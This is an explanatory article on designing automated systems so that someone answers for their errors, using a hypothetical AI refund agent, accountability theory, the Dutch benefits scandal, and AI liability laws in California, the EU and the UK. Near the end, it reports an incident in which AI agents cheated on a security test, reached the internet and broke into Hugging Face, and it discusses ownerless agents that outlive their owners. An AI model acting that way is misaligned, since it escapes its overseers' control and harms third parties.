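# Designing automated systems so that a responsible party answers for their errors

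## What it means for someone to answer for an automated system's error

Automated systems now make decisions that clerks, pilots and caseworkers used to make, and some of those decisions are wrong. A person affected by a clerk's mistake usually knows whom to ask about it, but several organisations may have contributed to a software error, and each can blame another. Designing for accountability means building and running a system so that, for every error, some person or organisation (the answerable party) has to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences.

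Research on this question draws on public administration, moral philosophy, computer security and the study of accidents, and these fields do not agree on what accountability is. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. This is a practical problem for designers, who cannot test a system for accountability without defining it.

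### The refund agent

For example, an online kitchenware retailer might have its refunds handled by an AI agent, a system that can act through software tools as well as produce text. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the message, looks up the order and the courier's record, compares them with the retailer's returns policy, and either refunds the money or refuses. An AI company trained the underlying language model. A software firm, the developer, built the agent on that model. The retailer is the deployer because it puts the agent to use. An operations manager at the retailer approved the launch after watching a demonstration.

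The agent wrongly refuses one refund and wrongly grants another. It refuses $240 to a customer who sent back a coffee machine on day 40, although the retailer had extended its return period from 30 days to 60 for the holidays. The web team had changed the policy on the site, but nobody had passed the change on to the agent. It also pays $240 to a customer who says a parcel never arrived, because the model misread the courier's record, which shows a signature.

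What caused an error, who must answer for it and who must pay are separate questions. An out-of-date file caused the coffee machine refusal, but a file cannot answer for an error. The retailer is the obvious candidate to explain the refusal, though the law has its own rules on who must do so. The money might come from the retailer, from the software firm under its contract, or from an insurer that knew nothing about the agent.

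*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) treats causality as a prerequisite for accountability, since a designer who cannot trace effects to causes has little to build an account on. But a complete causal account can leave open who owes it to whom. Knowing who must pay settles even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must compensate leaves out much of responsibility. If the retailer refunds the $240 and looks no further, the old policy file stays in place. In what follows, attribution means linking an error to the party that answers for it, as distinct from finding its technical cause.

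### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

Much of computer science has borrowed its definition of accountability from a 2007 article about European government, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a boss. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose and recommend. For Bovens, consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

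The definition excludes much of what people call accountability. Suppose the retailer publishes every refund decision on a web page. Bovens would count this as transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Accountability also requires somebody specific who can read the page, ask why the coffee machine customer got nothing, and act if the answer is bad.

One actor usually faces several forums, and a party can be an actor in one relationship and a forum in another. The retailer answers to its customers, to a consumer ombudsman and to the courts. The software firm answers to the retailer, and the operations manager answers to her director. Bovens points out that different forums want different information and judge by different standards, so an account that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a customer.

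The agent itself is a poor fit for the actor's role. Cranefield and Oren think software agents could take part in accountability by giving accounts to one another and changing their plans as a result, and they expect the prospect of sanctions to steer a rational agent. That could make the refund agent better at its job, but it does little for a customer who is $240 short, because the agent has no money or reputation of its own to lose. The forum eventually needs a person or an organisation in the actor's role.

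Definitions also differ on what an actor can face consequences for, and the difference affects design. Kacianka explains that the political scientist Staffan Lindberg allows sanctions for failing to inform or explain, and keeps these separate from sanctions for the decision itself. On that narrower reading, a retailer that candidly admits a wrongful refusal has met its obligation. Under Bovens's definition, it could still face consequences for the refusal. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that the public expects when a service fails, and all four apply here: redress (the $240), compensation for harm (the wait), a sanction on whoever was responsible, and a guarantee of non-repetition (a reliable way for policy changes to reach the agent).

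### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it. All four are present in the refund case.

She called one barrier the problem of many hands. The web team, the software firm, the AI company and the manager each contributed to the refund agent's conduct, but none of them decided to refuse the coffee machine refund. Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. The software firm does this when it tells the retailer that every language model misreads a record now and then, even though somebody could have tested for the fault. People also blame the computer, as the retailer's support clerk does when she tells the customer that "the system" turned the claim down. The last barrier is ownership without liability. The AI company keeps its rights in the model and charges for every use, but its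 terms of service disclaim responsibility for what the model does.

Bovens, who studied the problem of many hands in public bodies long before AI agents, describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the whole organisation to account without looking for responsible individuals. It can hold the top official to account, who takes the blame publicly and then deals with subordinates internally. It can pick any member and hold that person answerable for everything, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person on their actual contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate. It also needs the most information, and for the refund agent that information may not exist unless someone designed the system to keep it.

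### Completeness and accuracy

Attribution can fail in two ways. In a missed attribution, nobody can find a party to answer for the error. In a false attribution, someone blames a party that did not cause the error or could not have prevented it. Computer scientists who work on networks of machines with different owners have defined both failures exactly.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, call a machine correct if it follows an agreed protocol and faulty if it does not. In their toy protocol each machine has 10 units of storage to lend. A machine that has already lent 5 and then grants a request for 8 has broken the protocol. An ideal fault detector would have two properties:

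- Completeness: whenever a machine becomes faulty, all correct machines expose it.
- Accuracy: no correct machine ever exposes another correct machine.

The PeerReview system comes close to both. Every machine keeps a log that reveals tampering, and other machines, called its witnesses, replay the log through a reference copy of the software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the witnesses have proof of a fault. A machine that fails to respond is only "suspected", because the network may be slow, and it can clear itself by answering.

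Full completeness requires many witnesses and messages. If at most a tenth of 1,000 machines are faulty, each machine needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one check is honest, and message traffic grows with the square of the number of machines. Haeberlen and colleagues show that accepting a 1% chance that some machine has only faulty witnesses reduces the number needed from 100 to 5. This slightly weakens completeness, because some faults may escape detection, but it preserves accuracy, because the system still never exposes a correct machine.

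A business can make the opposite trade-off without noticing. Suppose the refund agent makes 100 errors in a month. The retailer's stale policy file caused 60, a bug in the software firm's code caused 25, and the model's misreadings caused 15. If the retailer blames all three companies for every error, no party at fault escapes, but two companies are wrongly blamed each time. If it blames a company only when it has proof, and the records prove 40 cases, it makes no false attributions but misses 60. If it instead makes the operations manager answer for everything, the register looks complete because her name is beside all 100 errors. But she wrote neither the file nor the code, so every entry is false, and the retailer has stopped looking for the parties at fault.

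Research on electronic voting adds a refinement that matters when the suspects are organisations. Küsters and Müller (2017), in *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems*, restate a definition from Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*. A judge examines a run of the system and issues a verdict, which is a logical formula built from statements of the form dis(a), "party a misbehaved". The designer writes down constraints of the form

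α ⇒ ψ₁ | ψ₂ | … | ψₖ

where α is a kind of failure and each ψ is a verdict. Whenever α occurs, the judge must be able to state at least one of the listed verdicts, or a stronger one. The system is accountable to within a tolerance δ if, whatever an attacker does, the probability that the judge falls short stays below δ, give or take a negligible amount. The judge must also be fair, which means stating false verdicts only with negligible probability.

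Let α be "the agent refused a refund that was due", and let dis(X) mean that X misbehaved. Under the strong constraint α ⇒ dis(retailer) | dis(software firm) | dis(AI company), the judge must name one of the three. A weak constraint is α ⇒ dis(retailer) ∨ dis(software firm) ∨ dis(AI company), where ∨ means "or" inside a single verdict, so the judge may say only that "it was one of them". That verdict is true and accuses no innocent party, but no one faces consequences because of it. Küsters and Müller call such verdicts "fuzzy" and too weak for practical purposes. They want even the least informative verdict a system allows to identify at least one party that misbehaved.

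These definitions only partly apply to the refund agent. PeerReview requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often do not. It also takes the protocol as given, and Haeberlen and colleagues note that an action can follow a protocol's terms while violating its intent. The agent that refused the coffee machine refund followed its policy file exactly. A log also cannot show whether outside input was true, such as a customer's claim that a parcel never arrived. Küsters and Müller describe the general problem of defining who actually caused a failure as very tricky and, as of 2017, unsolved.

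### Accountability sinks and moral crumple zones

Outside computer science, the two failures have names from the study of organisations and accidents. The economist Dan Davies coined "accountability sink" for a structure that absorbs responsibility, so that nobody answers for a decision. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve a balance sheet. Later a guest arrives and finds no room ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to reach the executive. According to Davies, a sink works because the people a decision affects cannot influence the system that produced it.

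Sometimes there is hardly a decision behind an error. Davies gives the example of Fox News's false stories about voting machines. Apparently nobody chose to lie, but staff understood that they had to keep the audience, and this led to the stories. Wrongful refusals by the refund agent could rise in the same way, without anyone ordering them, if the retailer rewarded its support department for low refund totals and the software firm tuned the agent to please the retailer.

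Ordinary management thus often leads to missed attribution, and some people defend certain sinks. For false attribution, Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, introduced that term for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects "the integrity of the technological system, itself", according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016).

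The clearest example in the Slate article is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Brazil to France when it entered a storm and ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the aircraft to a crew with unreliable instruments and little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. The crew put the plane into a stall from which they never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots did make the fatal inputs, but calling the crash "pilot error" leaves out the blocked probes, the abrupt handover and the years of automation that had given the crew few chances to practise. MIT Technology Review draws a parallel with the crash of an Uber self-driving car, and distinguishes who deserves the blame for such an accident from who gets it.

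Elish's other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A few famous accidents can show how blame shifts to the nearest human but not how often it does, and Davies's examples have the same limit. The cases are still specific enough to warn designers, especially alongside a rule of Davies's that A Working Library quotes, which holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they are able to change it. In an accountability sink, the people who can change the decision are out of reach, while in a moral crumple zone the person within reach can't change it. The refund agent can produce both from a single error if the customer with the coffee machine finds nobody to complain to and the retailer dismisses the operations manager after a newspaper reports the story.

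### The dispute over responsibility gaps

Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for certain errors made by automated systems. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He starts from the idea that it is fair to blame people only for what they could control and foresee. He argues that a system that learns comes to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so neither meets the conditions for blame, and the machine cannot be blamed either. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons, where the harm may be a war crime.

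*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) contrasts these "fatalists" with "deflationists" such as Peter Königs, who argues that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap. He argues that our practices of responsibility are flexible enough to cope, and he emphasizes forward-looking responsibility, in which people take responsibility for correcting what went wrong.

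Whether someone can fairly be blamed for a system's error depends largely on what they have to foresee. No one at the retailer could have predicted that the model would misread that particular courier's record that day, but anyone who had tested the agent on a few thousand old claims would have known roughly how often it misreads a claim. Responsibility gaps are everywhere if fair blame requires foreseeing the individual error. But if foreseeing the kind of error is enough, the retailer and the software firm have plenty to answer for, and the stale policy file was an oversight rather than a gap. The fatalists' case is stronger where a system meets situations unlike any that its makers tested.

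Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An error may leave nobody culpable while a company still owes the public an explanation. For Bovens, an accountable actor has to explain its conduct and face consequences, even if it isn't guilty of anything. Kroll insists in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that the creators, operators and controllers of computer systems can and must answer for the outcomes.

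A designer persuaded by Matthias should restrict the refund agent to conduct that people can predict, and should keep it away from decisions whose harms nobody could remedy. One persuaded by Königs or Tigard can allow it more freedom, but has to make sure the institutions have a party with a duty to correct errors and the records that let it do so.

Tibebu and Shemtaga have stated the fatalist worry as a theorem about dividing responsibility among the individual members of a group of humans and AI agents. They set four requirements: no member bears responsibility without having contributed causally, no member bears more than that member could foresee, at least one member bears a non-trivial share for every type of outcome, and the shares add up to the whole. They proved, within their model, that no scheme can meet all four once the group contains a feedback loop between humans and AI agents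 and every AI agent is autonomous enough. More oversight or auditing does not help if the agents' autonomy stays the same.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: the share of an agent's actions that its human supervisor would not approve, and the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Under their theorem, accountability becomes impossible past a threshold of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest such loop, so the threshold is always at least one half. A refund agent whose decisions the manager would approve 95 times in 100 scores at most 0.05, far below the threshold, so the retailer can't use the theorem as an excuse. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their predictions on 3,000 synthetic groups, so how real deployments would score is an open question.

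Even above the threshold, a designer can give up one of the four requirements. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold several defendants liable together for a harm that nobody can divide between them. The retailer could also drop the limit on foresight for itself by accepting, before launch, that it will answer for the agent's errors whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

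## Deciding which party answers

A retailer that agrees before launch to answer to customers for its agent's errors still has to decide who inside the company will explain an error like the coffee machine refusal and correct the policy file. It may also want a supplier to bear part of the cost. These parties are easier to choose before the first error, when nobody yet has a reason to shift blame.

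The designer starts by listing everyone whose decisions shape what the system does. For each kind of error the system is likely to make, the designer then asks four questions about every party on the list:

- Control: could this party have prevented the error, or stopped it?
- Knowledge: did it know, or should it have known, that errors of this kind would happen?
- Freedom: could it have acted otherwise, or would someone have overruled it?
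- Means: can it put the error right and pay for the damage?

A party that passes all four tests can fairly answer for that kind of error. If nobody passes, the first such error will probably lead to a missed attribution. If the organisation has already named someone who fails the test of control or knowledge, it has set up a false attribution to that person.

The list of parties to consider is usually longer than people expect. For the refund agent, it includes the AI company, the software firm and the operations manager. It also includes the web team that edits the returns page, the finance director who sets a target for refund totals, the support clerk who handles complaints, and the courier whose records the agent reads.

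### The Delft conditions for responsibility

The questions about control, knowledge and freedom come from moral philosophy. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022), from Delft University of Technology, turns them into a framework for designers. It works backwards from the excuses people tend to make when something valuable breaks: that they didn't do it, had no choice or didn't know what was happening. Each excuse, if true, removes a condition for holding the person responsible. The framework groups these conditions under three headings: moral agency (understanding the moral significance of an action and being able to act on that understanding), freedom and control, and knowledge.

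These excuses have two limits. Ignorance does not excuse people who should have found out. Someone who chooses to use an algorithm for sensitive decisions also cannot blame its output, because that choice makes them responsible for how the decisions are made. Both limits apply to a retailer that launched an agent after watching one demonstration.

The framework covers only human beings. Sattlegger and colleagues assume that machines and organisations cannot be morally responsible, although people who represent an organisation may be responsible in their official roles. Bovens's definition of accountability has no such limit, so a company can still be the answerable party. The Delft conditions also don't include the question about means. One can blame a person who has no money, but a customer who is owed $240 needs a party that can pay.

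Sattlegger and colleagues then distinguish five duties that a person may have, drawing on the philosopher Robert Goodin for the first four and on Van den Hoven's own earlier work for the last:

- Task responsibility: seeing to it that something happens, such as customers getting the refunds they are owed.
- Negative task responsibility: seeing to it that nobody comes to harm in the process.
- Self-monitoring responsibility: checking from time to time that the process still works, and changing it if it doesn't.
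- Supervisory responsibility: seeing to it that other people do their part.
- Meta-task responsibility: seeing to it that people have the conditions they need to do a task and answer for it.

Meta-task responsibility makes the framework useful before anything goes wrong. If the operations manager must answer for the refund agent's error rate but never receives the figures, she lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires. Whoever gave her the job then has a duty either to supply the figures or to stop naming her as the responsible party.

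### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Sattlegger and colleagues applied the framework to a scandal that brought down the Dutch government. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for fraud risk. Civil servants examined the applications that scored above 0.8 and, each month, 30 to 100 of the next highest-scoring ones. The system approved the rest automatically. The model used several dozen indicators, including income, the number of children and the distance from home to the childcare centre. Until October 2018, it also raised the scores of applicants who were not Dutch nationals.

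A civil servant who received a flagged application saw only the total score, not the reasons for it, and had no discretion about whether to investigate. Families had to pay back up to five years of benefits over errors as small as a missing signature. Anyone who owed more than €3,000 was automatically labelled as having shown "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out paying in instalments. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received that label from 2012 to 2019, and 94% of those judgments were wrong. Because the label followed from the size of the debt, that figure does not measure the model's error rate. Sattlegger and colleagues trace the harm mainly to the sanctions policy, with the model as one part of the larger system.

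They went through the people involved and found that each group lacked something:

- The civil servants had neither knowledge of how the model worked nor freedom to ignore it. Some of them did protest to their managers, but the department's legal advice was that it was merely carrying out existing law.
- The developers worked under spending cuts and political pressure to catch fraud, while the authority had to finance enforcement out of repayments and fines.
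- The applicants did not know that an algorithm was involved, rarely learned why they had failed, and had no workable way to appeal.

Sattlegger and colleagues conclude that it would be unfair to hold any of these groups morally responsible. They tried to assign duties to individuals but ended up assigning them to departments and ministries, because nobody had designed the system with individual responsibility in mind.

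This result may be partly due to their evidence, which came entirely from official and independent reports. Those reports made it hard to tell one unit's contribution from another's, let alone one person's. They are also lenient with the developers. They find that the developers violated a duty by deliberately including nationality, but excuse them because they were under pressure. If political pressure and a tight budget are enough to remove freedom, hardly anyone in a large organisation will count as responsible. A better test is whether the person could have refused or escalated without facing worse consequences than a reasonable person would accept.

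The case shows that the framework can diagnose a failure after the fact. Nobody has yet shown that organisations that apply it in advance make fewer errors or attribute them better. Sattlegger and colleagues also note that a fair attribution may still do little to prevent harm.

### The test applied to the refund agent

The following table applies the four questions to the coffee machine refusal, where the returns page had changed but the agent's policy file had not.

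| Party | Control | Knowledge | Freedom | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Yes, it owns both the page and the file | Yes, it made the change | Yes | Yes |
| Software firm | In part, as it could have built the agent to read the live page | It should have known that policies change | Yes, at the design stage | Yes, for its own code |
| AI company | No | No | Yes | Money, but no access to the file |
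| Operations manager | Only if she can edit the file or pause the agent | Only if someone tells her about changes | Only if her director would accept a pause | No |
| Web team | It could have passed the change on | No, it didn't know the agent kept a separate copy | Yes | No |
| Support clerk | No | Only after the complaint | No | No |

The retailer meets the test on every question, but no single person within it does. The web team knew about the policy change but not that it mattered to the agent. Nobody told the manager, who knew about the agent, that the policy had changed. The retailer can fix this easily by requiring the web team to notify her before it publishes a new returns policy, and by giving her the right to pause the agent until its file matches the new policy. She can then fairly answer for out-of-date policies, in the sense of explaining and correcting them, though the company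 still pays for the errors.

The answer is different for the parcel refund because the model misread a courier's record. The AI company controls the model but never sees the record and doesn't know what its customers use the model for. The software firm chose the model and could have tested it on old claims. Suppose it did, found one misreading in 200, and told the retailer, which launched anyway. The retailer then answers for misreadings at about that rate. If the firm had kept the figure to itself, it would answer to the retailer for them. Disclosure can therefore move responsibility to the party that receives the information, provided that party is free to act on it.

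This kind of test works only for errors that somebody thought to list, so the designer also needs a default party to answer for the rest. The retailer is the natural choice because it decided to use the agent, saves money by doing so, and can switch the agent off.

### What the law already settles

The retailer and its suppliers can divide the cost of errors between themselves by contract, but they have less freedom over what they owe to outsiders, as Air Canada learned in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, recounts the case from a BBC report. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before flying, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot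 was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a customer read it on a static page or got it from a chatbot. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so this well-known case has limited weight as precedent. Still, the retailer using the refund agent would struggle to show that its case is different. The customer with the coffee machine has an even stronger claim than Moffatt did, because the retailer's returns page supports it.

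California has since barred the airline's first argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil suit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), a record of the bill's text and history, the defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

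Legislators added these exceptions late, in September 2025, after two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the earlier wording as a ban on any evidence about the AI system. The Assembly accepted the amended bill by 78 votes to 0.

The bill's analysts give the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without testing how it handles construction zones. A car using the software accelerates into a closed road and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to prove that the company owed a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused the injury. The company can still argue that the car's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, no defendant had ever won with the autonomy argument, so the law does more to block a future defense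 than to change current practice. The law also doesn't settle which party is responsible. All three companies behind the refund agent developed, modified or used it, so none of them could blame the agent, but each could still blame the other two.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further in identifying a defendant, so an injured person should always have someone to sue. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states must pass by that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can turn to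 the importer or the manufacturer's representative or, if there is neither, to a company that stored and shipped the product. A distributor becomes liable if it is asked to name one of these parties or its own supplier and cannot do so within a month.

The directive also helps claimants who would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complex system. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, though this will be harder for a company that keeps poor records.

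The directive doesn't cover the wrongly refused $240 refund, which falls under contract and consumer law. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. The directive would matter to the same retailer if the software in an oven it had sold started a fire.

The EU's AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which is roughly the developer, and fewer on the deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not deciding refunds. If the retailer began using its agent to decide which customers may pay by instalments, it would become the provider of a high-risk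 system. The software firm would then have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change of use. A designer should repeat the four questions whenever the purpose changes, because the answers may change.

### Britain's design for self-driving vehicles

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the fullest attempt so far to decide, before errors occur, who will answer for them. Traffic law has long relied on the driver to steer, look after the vehicle and take the blame. The Act divides that role among up to three parties.

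Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to drive itself safely and legally. In *Liability to Licensing* (2026), a guide to the British rules, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects this to be the manufacturer or the software developer in most cases. To qualify, the entity must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to do the job. A public register records which entity answers for which authorisation.

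For journeys with nobody in a position to drive, such as a robotaxi ride, the Act adds a licensed operator. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey, and must meet the same conditions of repute, finance and competence.

In other cars a person sits at the controls without using them. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on, and the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. The immunity has four exceptions:

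- The car has asked the person to take over, and the time allowed for doing so has run out.
- The person walks away from a car that has stopped or parked illegally.
- The car uses a road without paying the toll or charge.
- The car is driving itself outside its authorised places and conditions because the person tampered with it, or knew that someone else had.

All of these exceptions depend on something the person can do or avoid doing. The riskiest is the handover, where the crew of Air France 447 got into trouble, so the Act sets conditions on it. The request to take control must, so far as is reasonably practicable, be perceptible to any lawful user, including one with a disability, and leave enough time to prepare and take over. The car has to keep driving safely in the meantime, give a further alert when the time runs out, and cope safely if nobody responds. If it fails to cope safely,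 the person stays immune. In the Delft vocabulary, this is a meta-task responsibility, and the government has to write it into the conditions for authorising a car.

Anyone who relies on the immunity in a criminal case must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, and the best evidence will usually be in the car's own data. Each authorisation has to specify how the feature switches on and off, so that people can tell which mode the car was in.

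The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle commits a traffic infraction, meaning anything that would have been an offence or led to a penalty charge if a person had been driving. A company that gives the government false safety information commits a crime. So does the individual it has nominated as responsible for that information, unless that individual took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen for the company's more serious offence, which applies when someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The nominated individual must consent to the role. Britain's Senior Managers Regime applies a similar idea to banks.

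Compensation is handled separately, under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whichever party was at fault, so an injured cyclist does not have to wait while a carmaker and a software company argue about the cause.

Most of this is not yet in effect. As of its last update in June 2026, UK Parliament's official text marked Part 1, which creates the self-driving entity and the operator, as not in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on a draft in June, and the law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Only an authorised vehicle can have a user-in-charge,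 so nobody can benefit from the immunity yet.

Part 5, a permit scheme for passenger services, has been in force since 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* notes that the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules was not brought into force with it. The government grants the permits, and in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Nobody had launched a fully driverless passenger service anywhere in Europe as of October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

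London's first robotaxi service operates outside the new scheme. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences. A licensed driver sits in every car, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. The Act's drafters meant to free a person in roughly that position from this responsibility. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of obtaining a permit by September. Until one obtains a permit, the human in the seat remains the answerable party and could become a moral crumple zone. The Act has no operating record from which to judge whether its division of roles would do better.

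### One name or several

Organisations often assume they must either name one answerable person or share responsibility among several parties. Naming one person lets a customer or regulator know whom to ask, though that person may have had no control over what went wrong. Sharing responsibility reflects how errors arise, but it lets each party blame the others.

A panel of 29 experts convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group in September 2026 advised organisations both to name a single responsible party and to divide responsibility into shares. That advice is workable if the named party answers to outsiders for the whole result and the shares apply among the parties behind it. Britain's insurer-first rule works this way, and so does joint liability under the Product Liability Directive, which lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company and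 leaves the companies to divide the bill afterwards.

The retailer answers to customers for the refund agent's errors, and no customer has to find out what caused them. In the month with 100 errors, the stale policy file caused 60, a code bug 25 and the model's misreadings 15. If all of them were wrongful refusals, and each cost the retailer $30 in staff time and goodwill payments on top of the refund it already owed, the retailer would spend $3,000. It would then claim $750 from the software firm for the bug. Who pays the $450 for misreadings would depend on whether the firm had disclosed the error rate. The retailer would bear the remaining $1,800, which would give the manager a good reason to fix the policy file.

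Contracts can undermine this arrangement. If the software firm has capped its liability at a month's fees, or the AI company has excluded its liability altogether, the retailer bears costs it could not have prevented. The retailer should check for such terms before launch, while it can still negotiate, insure or choose another supplier.

When an agent harms a stranger, courts will face the same division without a contract to guide them. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) suggests looking at how the user and the agent worked together. He separates three kinds of case: the agent was purely a tool, the user and agent planned together, or the agent drifted on its own. When the agent was a tool, ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings would apply. The refund agent mostly fits here, since it applies a policy that the retailer wrote. For joint planning, Yao draws on how the common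 law treats people who act in concert. Drift is the difficult category because, as he describes it, the user has not fully chosen the harmful path and the developer has not specifically foreseen it. Naming a default party in advance is most useful in these cases.

### Systems without an owner

All of these methods assume that there is an owner to find. Three Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, have proposed a way of sorting AI systems that makes the assumption explicit. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, traces it to medieval English law, which treated domestic dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves differently. The scholars sort systems by how much risk they pose and by whether anyone can be held to account for them:

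| | Someone can be held to account | Nobody can be held to account |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that ranks emergency patients | "Wolf": an agent that earns money and creates further agents |

The Harvard proposal uses the example of MyCity, a New York City chatbot for people starting or running a business. In 2024 users discovered that it was telling business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers. Under the proposal, the city is still responsible for correcting the chatbot's mistakes and compensating anyone they harm, because it put the chatbot to use.

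The proposal gives the right answer for MyCity, but it is coarse. The harm would not be small for an employee who lost her job because her boss followed the chatbot's advice. Risk also depends on what a system can access. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, which would move the refund agent towards the pit bull category. The proposal also covers only whether an owner exists, so a designer still needs the four questions to choose between the retailer, the software firm and the AI company.

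Wolves, the agents without owners, are the hardest category. Weinstock describes two ways an agent might lose its owner. Agents may delegate to other agents through thousands of layers, until no one can connect an action to the person who started the process. Or someone may set an agent running and forget it, which he compares to a stray dog. Farrar's article offers a real incident from July 2026 as one version of the danger. AI agents from OpenAI, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that an owner can lose control, which is a reason to hold the owner to a stricter standard. But it is poor evidence that ownerless agents are already a serious problem, because everyone knows whose agents those were. Weinstock's other examples, such as agents that steal from cryptocurrency wallets, are more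 relevant, though he calls the harms so far relatively limited.

His practical suggestion is a digital dog collar, an identifier that links an agent to its owner. A bank's website could turn away any agent without one, and a shop could let such agents browse but not buy. This would make ownerless agents less useful and therefore rarer. It would not protect people who deal with sites that don't check, or help anyone whom an ownerless agent has already harmed.

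Where no person can be held responsible, some scholars would make the agent itself a legal person that people can sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* without claiming that AI is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote. Their example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is no responsible person to find.

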